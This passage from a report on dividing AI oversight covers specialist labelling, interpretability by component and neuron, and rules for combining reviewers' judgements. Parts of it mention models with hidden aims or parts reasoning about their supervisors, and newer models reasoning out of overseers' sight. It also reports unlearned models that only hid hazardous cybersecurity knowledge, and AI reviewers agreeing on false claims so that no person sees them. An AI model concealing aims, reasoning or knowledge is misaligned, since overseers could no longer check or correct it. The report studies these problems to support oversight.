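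Wang and colleagues also found that simulated labels made training image classifiers look much easier than it was. On the ten-class set, the best method reached 64.2% accuracy with error-free simulated labels and 38.1% with labels from people. Ordinary labels gave 82.8%. Removing the mistaken labels closed most of the gap between simulated and human labels. Training a classifier is a different task from estimating accuracy, but the result is a good reason to test partitioned supervision with real specialists before relying on it.

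The mistakes may also be related to whether the model's answers are correct. In the 5% example, the estimate would drop to 0.55 if all the mistaken rejections fell on cases the model got right, and rise to 0.75 if they all fell on cases it got wrong. The second possibility is worse for oversight, and it is plausible because an unusual case could mislead both the specialist and the model.

Specialists can also wrongly say yes to a case outside their field. In *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003) gave 32 board-certified physicians from four branches of internal medicine four patient cases each. The physicians tended to "pull" cases towards their own specialty, thinking of more diagnoses within it and considering those more likely. This matters most when there are many fields, because nearly every specialist who receives a case is then outside its field.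 If specialists wrongly claim 5% of the cases outside their field, 13% of the yeses are false with four fields and 43% with 16. Those false yeses would enter the calculation as ordinary labels.

### Two right answers, or none

The formula assumes that every question has exactly one right answer, but patients often have several diseases at once, and doctors often fail to notice. In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, general practitioners and psychiatrists watched videos of eight cases. They missed 71% of the cases with more than one disease, but saw a second disease in only 7% of the cases that had just one. The formula can be wrong even if specialists judge perfectly. If every patient had two of the four diseases and the model named one of them correctly 70% of the time, each exposed error would represent two actual errors. The formula would multiply the exposed errors by three instead, giving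 an accuracy of 55%.

The list of fields must also be complete. If the right answer is missing from a list of four, every specialist correctly says no and the model is always wrong. The model still avoids the rejected answer three times out of four, so the formula gives an accuracy of 25% on such questions.

A catch-all category makes the list of fields complete, but it has no obvious specialist. In the medical abstracts dataset, this category is called "general pathological conditions" and contains 4,805 of the 14,438 abstracts. According to *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), it covers conditions such as fever and fatigue and overlaps with the specific disease groups. A real cardiologist might reasonably see an abstract about inflammation around the heart as part of cardiology, even though the dataset puts it in the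 general category.

### Why the choice must be random

Hospitals normally send patients to the specialist who seems most likely to help, not to a random one. The rejected answers would therefore mostly be plausible ones, which a model is also more likely to give. In the example with four answers, if the rejected answer matched the model's error half the time instead of a third of the time, a model with 70% accuracy would get an estimate of 55%.

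Letting reviewers choose which answer to reject could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues' workers preferred to reject labels that were easy to rule out, such as animals when the image showed a vehicle. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) describes the resulting imbalance between classes as relatively low, but a good model rarely gives obviously wrong answers. If the rejected answer matched the model's error only one time in six, the estimate would be 85%.

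*Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019) describes earlier work that allows for such preferences by estimating how likely people are to reject each wrong answer. Wang and colleagues could calculate those probabilities because they already knew what was in the images. An overseer would need at least some ordinary labels to do the same.

Referrals between doctors work very differently from this procedure. Scott and Campbell (2018), in *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses*, describe a specialist who rules out a joint or muscle problem and sends the patient to a neurologist on a "best guess". They warn that patients can end up in a "pass the parcel" series of referrals, with each specialist overestimating the signs of serious disease in their own field. Random assignment avoids guessing where to send the patient, but specialists then spend most of their time on cases outside their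 field.

### Finding the wrong answers

The method measures average accuracy but cannot check each answer. Out of 100 rejections in the first example, ten match the model's answer and show that it is wrong. Another 20 of the model's answers are wrong, but the method cannot distinguish them from the 70 correct ones. A hospital could use the estimate to decide whether to buy the model, but not whether to follow its advice about a particular patient. Average accuracy would also be a poor measure of the risk from a model that was nearly always right but occasionally did something very harmful.

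Asking specialists whether the model's answer is right would find its errors directly. In *One-bit Supervision for Image Classification*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2020) had people say whether a model's label for an image was correct. Three labellers took an average of 2.72 seconds per image, compared with about a minute to find the right label among 1,000, and their precision was 92.3%. A hospital could send each case to a specialist in the field the model named and ask whether the model was right. If the specialists were reliable, 400 such questions would reveal every wrong answer and measure accuracy with a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.4 for random assignment.

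Random assignment still has the advantage that the hospital can use the same labels to assess any number of models. If specialists instead judge a model's own answers, a new model that answers differently needs new judgements. Reusing labels is particularly useful when a program is searching through many possible workflows.

The specialist also does not see the model's answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, most of them with advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists gave the same diagnosis between 25% and 80% of the time, depending on how GPT-4 presented it and whether its explanation was correct. Hiding the model's answer would not be enough if the hospital always sent cases to the field the model named, because a cardiologist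 who knew this could infer the answer from receiving the case.

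## Dividing by component: one person for each part of the network

Specialists who judge a model's answers don't learn how the model reached them. To find that out, someone has to examine the network. The most literal way to divide that work is to give each reviewer one part to understand.

In 2020 the Circuits project, led by researchers at OpenAI, set out to do roughly this for InceptionV1, a network that recognises what is in a photograph. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, which the organisers thought was a lot but still few enough for a group of people to work through one at a time. They invited outside researchers to write short articles, each about a single circuit or a small family of features.

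### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron in InceptionV1 multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the neuron passes it on to the next layer. Otherwise it passes on zero. Researchers call this output the neuron's activation. Activity in one neuron increases activity in the next if the weight between them is positive and reduces it if the weight is negative.

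In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature as a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, which can be a single neuron. They argue that features typically respond to something a person can name, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cars because its weights make it active when a patch of the image has windows in the upper part and wheels in the lower part. One person could study the window neurons and another the wheel neurons. A third could then make sense of the car neuron using only their descriptions.

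A convincing description of a component requires much more evidence than a few pictures. Olah and colleagues gathered seven kinds of evidence for a family of neurons that detect curves. They generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, and these images showed curves. They collected photographs that activated it, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated the photographs until one neuron stopped responding and its neighbour became active. They worked out from the weights how the neurons combine earlier line and curve detectors, and checked that later neurons used their output to detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

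These reviewers were human specialists, and curve detectors are among the most thoroughly studied neurons in any network. Even so, the researchers could not rule out that a curve neuron also rarely responds to something else. Those rare responses would matter most to someone looking for harmful behaviour.

Other neurons did not fit a single description. One in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make the work hard to divide because a reviewer cannot describe their connections in one phrase. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

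### Rebuilding the network from descriptions

Even a careful description of a component may be wrong. Beth Barnes proposed a way around this in December 2021, in *Reverse engineering using interpretability*, which is to replace the original network with one rebuilt from the descriptions. For a network that recognises cars, the scheme would work like this:

1. Developers train a large network in the ordinary way and treat it as untrusted.
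2. Interpretability tools, probably automated ones, produce a description of each component. A low-level component might detect edges. A higher one might use the positions of windows, wheels and car bodies to work out where there is probably a car.
3. People read the descriptions and change what they don't like, for instance by removing a part that reasons about its human supervisors.
4. People do each component's job by hand on many examples. For the edge component, they mark which parts of an image contain edges. For the car component, they see only where the windows, wheels and car bodies are, and write down where the cars are likely to be.
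5. For each component, a small model learns to imitate the people's answers.
6. Developers connect the small models in the arrangement that the descriptions specify. They then train a single network to imitate the whole assembly, which would be very expensive to run.

The scheme is a relative of amplification in which training the first network, not a person, determines how to split up the task.

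The main attraction of dividing by component is that mistakes in the descriptions should make the new network less capable, not less safe. Suppose a component detects cars and also, very rarely, triggers dangerous behaviour that the reviewers missed. The people doing its job will mark only cars, so the new network will lack the dangerous behaviour. If the reviewers missed something useful instead, the new network will perform worse, and the developers will notice.

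This depends on the small models imitating people accurately on new examples of the same kind. The final network must also behave like the assembly it imitates, although developers could keep the assembly and run it on any case they wanted to check. People would have to supply examples for every component. To reduce that work, Barnes suggested training one general model to carry out any component's description as a person would.

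People may be unable to describe some parts of the network. Developers could leave such a part in place if it seemed harmless, or let a small unexplained network pass on extra information alongside the human-readable descriptions. Either compromise would recover some performance but give up some of the assurance the scheme was meant to provide. More seriously, the original network might represent the world in ways that have no human equivalent. People could then copy its arithmetic without knowing what any of it meant or whether the resulting answers were honest.

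Barnes also proposed a first experiment, which would need only about 100 images. Researchers would take a well-understood vision network and have a person do the job of one neuron. The person could replace a curve neuron by looking at the image and choosing the neuron's output values, or replace a dog neuron while seeing only the labelled activations of the previous layer. The researchers would measure how much the network's accuracy fell, and repeat the test with an AI model in the person's place. Nobody appears to have published the version with people. The handmade curve circuit is related, but its makers wrote weights instead of doing a neuron's job themselves.

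### How large should a component be?

Barnes had no solution to the problem of choosing the size of the pieces. The model that assesses clinical trials can illustrate the difficulty.

Suppose first that each piece is a single neuron's calculation. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that people understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, because each neuron performs simple arithmetic. A reviewer could describe a neuron perfectly, for example as "multiply these 5,000 inputs by these 5,000 weights and add". A network rebuilt from such descriptions would work as well as the original, but it would also keep any hidden aim, since nobody would have learned why the arithmetic leads the model to trust one trial and reject another.

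Now suppose a reviewer gets a large component labelled "decides whether doctors can trust the trial". Anyone can see why this component matters, and what it would mean if it favoured trials paid for by one company. But the reviewer would have to understand most of the model's assessment to describe the component accurately, and be able to assess whole trials to do the component's job by hand. The shortage of people who can assess whole trials was a reason for dividing the oversight.

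A component of intermediate size might become active when a report mentions patients dropping out. A person can describe this component and do the same task. If every part of the network were like this, Barnes's scheme would look much more practical. However, the description covers only what the model detects in the report. A reviewer could approve thousands of similar descriptions without finding out what the model uses the information for.

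Useful pieces may also be groups of neurons or other components, and then someone has to decide where one group ends and the next begins. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what separates one circuit from another, and that they have wrongly treated the question as a detail. The groups can be large even for simple abilities. Researchers traced how GPT-2 Small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards, completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to". They found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information from one word to another.

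### Scoring a description

An organiser who hands out components to many reviewers needs some way to tell good descriptions from bad ones. The usual method is to test whether someone who has only the description can predict the component's activations:

1. A describer looks at pieces of text that activate the neuron strongly and writes a short description.
2. A predictor, who sees the description but not the neuron, reads new text and guesses the activation at each word.
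3. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The table shows an invented example, in which two people have described the same neuron.

| | Forty | patients | dropped | out | in | May | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 | |
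| Guess from "people leaving a study" | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Guess from "patients" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.23 |

The second description is understandable if its writer saw only examples in which patients dropped out, because they all contain the word "patients". People can detect the mistake from the score without knowing the right answer.

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the whole procedure, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in the smaller and older GPT-2 and then to make the predictions. Cammarata recalled in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Also in 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had a human rater score neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not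 form any hypothesis about it.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple function, or that it has one and the describer missed it. A description can also be right about what activates a neuron and still leave out what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron becomes active did not mention "John". A reviewer who read only that description would have been puzzled that one neuron responded to both hacking and the Bible.

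### What 34 million features would require

After the disappointing results of 2023, much of the field stopped studying neurons directly and looked for better units to study. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list, called a dictionary. Ideally, each feature has a single meaning, even if the neurons do not. In 2024 Anthropic built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was about the Golden Gate Bridge.

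If people spent ten minutes describing each feature, all 34 million would take about 5.7 million hours, or about 3,100 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. The 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1 would take less than one person-year at the same rate. Many features in a large dictionary never become active, and reviewers could skip those, but describing even a third of the features would take more than 1,000 person-years.

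Ten minutes is probably too little. Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and thought they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. But 3,100 person-years of work is not impossible for a large company. Having to repeat much of it for the company's next model might be a bigger practical problem.

The calculation also leaves out how the features affect each other. If each feature had ten connections worth checking, at one minute per connection, the work would take another 3,100 person-years. Somebody would also have to find out which pairs of features matter, since most have little to do with each other. There are about 578 trillion pairs, and spending one second on each would take 89 million person-years.

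People could save time if features came in families, as curve detectors do. Someone who understands a detector for curves at one angle hardly needs ten minutes to understand the detector for the next angle. Anthropic researchers discussed this possibility when considering how anyone could understand a language model with millions of neurons and probably many more features. Most of their examples came from vision networks, because they had found such patterns much harder to discover in language models.

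Even a complete set of accurate descriptions would have covered only the dictionary, which is an approximation of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replaced the activity in one layer with a reconstruction from the best sparse autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Replacing several layers could make its predictions even worse. Reviewers of the dictionary could not have examined whatever it failed to capture, which might not be harmless.

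Some researchers doubted early on that people would ever take a large model apart in this way. Steiner (2022) argued in *Take 1* that safety plans that rely on translating a network into detailed, human-readable steps should have only very modest goals.

### The case that neurons are already clean

Cammarata now thinks the field gave up on neurons too soon. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated features in the same ones. If that were true, researchers would learn almost nothing about two features from seeing them share a neuron, and they would have to untangle the network before studying it.

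*Zoom In* gave the best-known example of superposition. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds only to cars, but in the next layer the car feature seemed to spread across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, believes they misread it. They had assumed that later neurons recover the car feature from those dog neurons, but Cammarata reports that no neuron does, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

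Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. When Cammarata trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated things.

A neuron in a language model can have positive or negative activations, and each sign counts as a separate "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots, while another 7% or so have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. Some jobs look unrelated until someone follows how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

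The 90% figure comes from preliminary checks, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Counting those weak activations may give it several jobs instead of one. The models, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron have all changed since the 1.7% figure from 2023, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much neurons have improved.

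Other studies support the general claim. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found that circuits made of neurons could be as sparse as circuits made of dictionary features, and they used this to build an automated method for tracing circuits. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers.

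In their results, facts were harder to find in one place, because it usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so someone who examined them could still see what they were for.

### An AI model in the neuron's place

The closest thing to Barnes's proposed test is an experiment by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. A judge model then made the predictions, so no step depended on a human reviewer.

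In one test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions slightly worse. They then replaced its activations with ones the judge had guessed from the description. When the neuron was strongly active, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. The scores from 2023 would have suggested a much worse result. Rebuilding a network would still be harder, because the output of one imitation would become the input of the next, and the errors could add up.

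In another test, the judge had to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. That accuracy is less useful than it may sound for finding rare events. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick out 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of the passages it picked would activate the neuron.

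The descriptions also work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations are the ones that matter, because switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This is good evidence about average performance, but a weak activation that mattered only in one unusual situation would hardly affect the average. The researchers also describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role related to tornadoes. The second role is harmless, but a reviewer who had looked at a few dozen typical examples would have been unlikely to find it.

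### What clean neurons would leave unsolved

If neurons really are clean, reviewers can study the model itself rather than an approximation. They can also give most neurons a short description that another reviewer can use, as with the window and wheel neurons in the car circuit. This would remove two serious objections to dividing a network among people, but there would still be far too many neurons for them to review.

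inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for each token if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. The test covered 23 models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of the same general design, though in one of them it grew by a factor of only 1.4.

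Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma model had a perfect description, a person who spent one second reading each description would need 79 hours to cover the 286,000 neurons that mattered for a single token. A 1,000-token assessment of a clinical trial would take about 44 person-years, although many of the same neurons would reappear. People could divide up the reading, but then nobody would have read enough to see how the neurons worked together, and harmless-looking neurons can jointly produce harmful behaviour.

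AI models already write the descriptions, and one could also read and summarise them. Overseers would then have to trust that model or check its work. A person could check 300 randomly chosen descriptions in 50 hours, at ten minutes each, and finding no mistakes would be good evidence that fewer than 1% of the descriptions were wrong. But 1% of 34 million is 340,000. A sample of 300 can show that the model writing the descriptions is generally reliable, but it will almost certainly miss a handful of wrong descriptions, including any that hide something dangerous.

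Accurate descriptions may also fail in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire researchers, who include Cammarata and Tigges, used to reach their conclusions. He or she suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safety training. This is reasonable because people look inside models partly to predict behaviour that ordinary use has not yet revealed. testingthewaters also suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should make the model's behaviour easier to predict than it is from the prompt alone.

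Some researchers have become more optimistic about neurons, but two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on problems that matter for safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into components. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

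One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so overseers who read only the written reasoning may miss more. That makes looking inside a model more important, but it does not require anyone to look at every part. In top-down monitoring, an investigator starts from a suspicious action and examines only the components that seem to have contributed to it.

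*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows how individual neurons can help with this kind of work. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple search to select a few relevant neurons, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also compared the same neurons before and after models received extra training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden.

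They used the same comparison on models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. An overseer who only asked such a model questions could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

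## Combining partial judgements into one verdict

However people divide the checking, someone has to combine the partial judgements into one decision. Suppose five specialists each check one part of the model's assessment of a heart-drug trial for a hospital, and put the chances that their parts are sound at 95%, 90%, 90%, 85% and 30%. Whether the hospital accepts the assessment depends heavily on the rule it uses to combine these estimates. In the table below, a false alarm means rejecting sound work and a miss means accepting flawed work.

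| Rule | Result here | What it assumes | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part must score at least 50% | Reject | One bad part ruins the whole | False alarms |
| Multiply the probabilities | 20% | The soundness of one part is unrelated to that of the others | False alarms, if flaws tend to occur together |
| Take the average | 78% | Strong parts make up for weak ones | Misses |
| Take the median | 90% | The typical part represents the whole | Misses |
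| Majority vote on each part | Needs several reviewers per part | Most reviewers are right and make different mistakes | Misses, if only one reviewer notices a flaw |
| A final reviewer decides | Depends on the reviewer | Someone can see how the parts fit together | Whichever error that reviewer is prone to |

Requiring every part to pass suits a chain of reasoning, where one false step can make the conclusion worthless. But the rule rejects more sound work as the number of parts grows. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound parts, a 20-part assessment with no flaws will fail 64% of the time. Ought's weakest-link rule, which worked this way, rejected more than half of the true claims about films.

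Multiplying the five estimates uses more of the information, but the result can be far off if the parts are related. Given only these estimates, the chance that the whole assessment is sound could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. It would be 30% if the other four parts were sound whenever the weakest one was.

Averages and medians work best when everyone estimates the same thing. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 people who guessed the weight of an ox at a fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. High guesses offset low ones. When specialists review different sections, however, a sound section on dosage does not make up for a serious mistake about missing data.

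An average also requires numbers on a meaningful scale, so grades such as "low risk" and "some concerns" have no average. The median and other percentiles only require grades that can be ranked. As Dietrich and List point out, a few absurd guesses would not have changed Galton's median. In oversight, this resistance to outliers can be a drawback, because the one extreme judgement may come from the only reviewer who found the problem. Using a low percentile gives sceptics more influence but also causes more false alarms.

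A final reviewer can ask whether the part that scored 30% matters. But answering that requires someone who understands the whole, and the work was divided to avoid needing such a person. The final reviewer may also share the specialists' mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses a model that weighs answers from other systems. Among systems with equal error rates, the most harmful is the one whose errors match the wrong answer that the model already ranks as most plausible. In Akinwande and colleagues' tests, having models reconcile disputed verdicts added little benefit beyond that of dividing the criteria.

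### Several reviewers for the same piece

An organiser who gives each piece to several reviewers has to decide how many of them must approve it. Suppose five reviewers each approve 80% of good work and 25% of bad work, and their errors are independent.

| Approvals needed | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.1% |
| At least three | 94% | 10% |
| At least one | Over 99.9% | 76% |

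If the five reviewers always made the same mistakes, every row would show 80% and 25%, because they would be acting as one reviewer.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested such rules on 174,384 votes by 28 language models. The models decided whether to accept factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions. Setting the number of approvals required by how serious each kind of error was, instead of always using a majority, reduced the average loss by about 13%. Also accounting for shared errors brought the reduction to about 16%. A hospital that worries more about misses than false alarms should therefore usually require more than a bare majority.

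Majority votes on the pieces can also contradict what most reviewers think of the whole. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes a court in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Suppose one judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and a third accepts only that the defendant broke it. A majority accepts each point, yet two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable.

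*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) explains two ways to avoid the contradiction. The judges can vote on each point and derive the conclusion from the results, which makes the defendant liable, or they can vote only on the conclusion, which makes the defendant not liable. Divided oversight normally has to use the first method, since nobody has judged the whole. If the two points were two parts of a trial assessment, the hospital would approve the assessment even though two of the three reviewers had found a flaw in it.

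Passing votes through intermediaries can change the result too. Suppose nine reviewers work in three groups of three. Two groups approve a piece by two votes to one, and the third rejects it unanimously. Only four of the nine reviewers approve, but if each group leader reports just the group's majority, two of the three leaders report approval. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the leaders can avoid this by reporting the number of approvals.

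### How errors accumulate

Like the 100 subanswers in amplification, 100 independent steps that are each 99% reliable have only a 37% chance of all being right.

Voting can help a great deal. With three independent votes on each step, the majority is wrong only if at least two voters are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance that all 100 steps are right is then about 97%.

Now suppose the voters share half of their errors. All three are wrong together on 0.5% of the steps, and on the rest each voter errs independently about 0.5% of the time. The chance of getting all 100 steps right falls to about 60%, and even an unlimited number of voters would raise it only to 61%.

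EleutherAI, an AI research group, gave an early example of errors building up in a real model. It had GPT-3 solve nested arithmetic problems, such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1, either by writing out the steps or by answering directly. In a harder, branched version, GPT-3 had to evaluate functions that each used the previous function several times. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

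| Depth | Nested, with steps | Nested, direct | Branched, with steps | Branched, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 15.4 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Steps helped at every depth but did not stop accuracy from collapsing. A single mistake often carried through to the final answer, and the steps also got worse as the problems grew. At depth 3, 46% of the nested answers had the wrong number of steps or a step that made no sense, often because of unbalanced brackets, compared with 4.5% at depth 1.

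EleutherAI also tested GPT-3 on multiple-choice word problems, in which the model first had to work out what to calculate. It scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, with or without worked examples. Current models are much better at arithmetic, but these tests still show that splitting a problem into steps is not enough if the steps are unreliable and nobody checks them.

### A million steps without a mistake

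In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) added voting to a much longer chain. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, chose each move in a separate set of calls. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

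If the right answer has a probability p on each vote and competes with one wrong answer, the chance that it is the first to get k votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a required lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle without a mistake. A lead of three raises that chance to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

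This worked partly because the steps were easy to define. Every position had one correct next move under the strategy, and a program could check whether two answers were identical. Each call needed only the current position and the previous move as context. The model also did not have to invent the strategy, and the system would have followed it even if it had been wrong.

On each step, voters must also be more likely to choose the right answer than any one wrong answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that, as the number of independent votes increases, the answer with the most votes converges on the right one only under this condition. If voters are more likely to choose a particular wrong answer, adding votes makes the right answer more likely to lose.

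Finally, the errors were mostly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step was wrong both times. At an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, each run would contain around ten errors, so this is good evidence that the runs shared fewer than half of their errors. But a test this small could easily have missed a few error-prone steps in a million.

Meyerson and colleagues found more steps than expected in which the first two votes were both wrong. They reduced the number by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning.

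One step still needed 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers shown for that step, the model had read a stack from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one. Two of these answers contained the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so they counted as separate candidates and split the votes for that move. The right answer eventually won, but a shared misreading like this could defeat a simpler vote.

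Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small test on tasks where the strategy is not given. Models split multiplication problems themselves and voted on both the splits and the answers. The models solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. A computer can still check the answers to these problems, unlike the question of whether a doctor can trust a clinical trial.

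### When voters share errors

Voting helps much less when models judge work by people or other models. When Li and Hai sampled the same model several times, it made nearly the same errors each time, and taking a majority of three samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001. The difference is probably that the Hanoi errors were mostly slips. Voting can correct a slip because the model may get the step right in other samples, but it will usually repeat a common misconception.

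Using different models helps more, but far less than using independent reviewers would. Li and Hai estimated an average correlation of about 0.6 in the underlying judgements of models from different families. In their mathematical model, if each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote of infinitely many reviewers would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

A simpler formula, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies to repeated attempts at maths problems, converts N voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

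N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. With ρ = 0.3, eight voters are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of voters is worth more than 3.3. (This correlation is on a different scale from Li and Hai's 0.6, so the formula does not apply to their figure.)

Majority voting can lose much of its benefit when the voters make similar errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) studied three models from different companies that made predictions about share prices. Their errors were so similar that the three models together were worth only 1.03 independent voters. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

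A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on questions about Colombian law, below the best model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Using better models or more votes may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), when the number of votes on a mathematical solution rose from 16 to 64, the share of incorrect solutions that one model rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on one set of problems and stayed at 35.6% on another.

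Shared errors are also a problem for systems that call in a person only when the AI reviewers disagree. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses "false consensus" for cases where all the reviewers accept the same false claim. Because the reviewers agree, the claim never reaches a person. People can catch such claims only if they also review some unanimous verdicts and their mistakes differ from the models', as those of the unaided participants in Shi and colleagues' study sometimes did.

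### Experts on different parts of one system

Voting combines several opinions about the same piece, but when specialists are responsible for different pieces, combining their judgements also requires accounting for how the pieces affect each other. The statisticians Jim Smith, Martine Barons and Manuele Leonelli have developed a theory of how to do this in what they call integrating decision support systems, where each panel of experts is responsible for one component and a decision-maker uses the panels' forecasts to compare policies.

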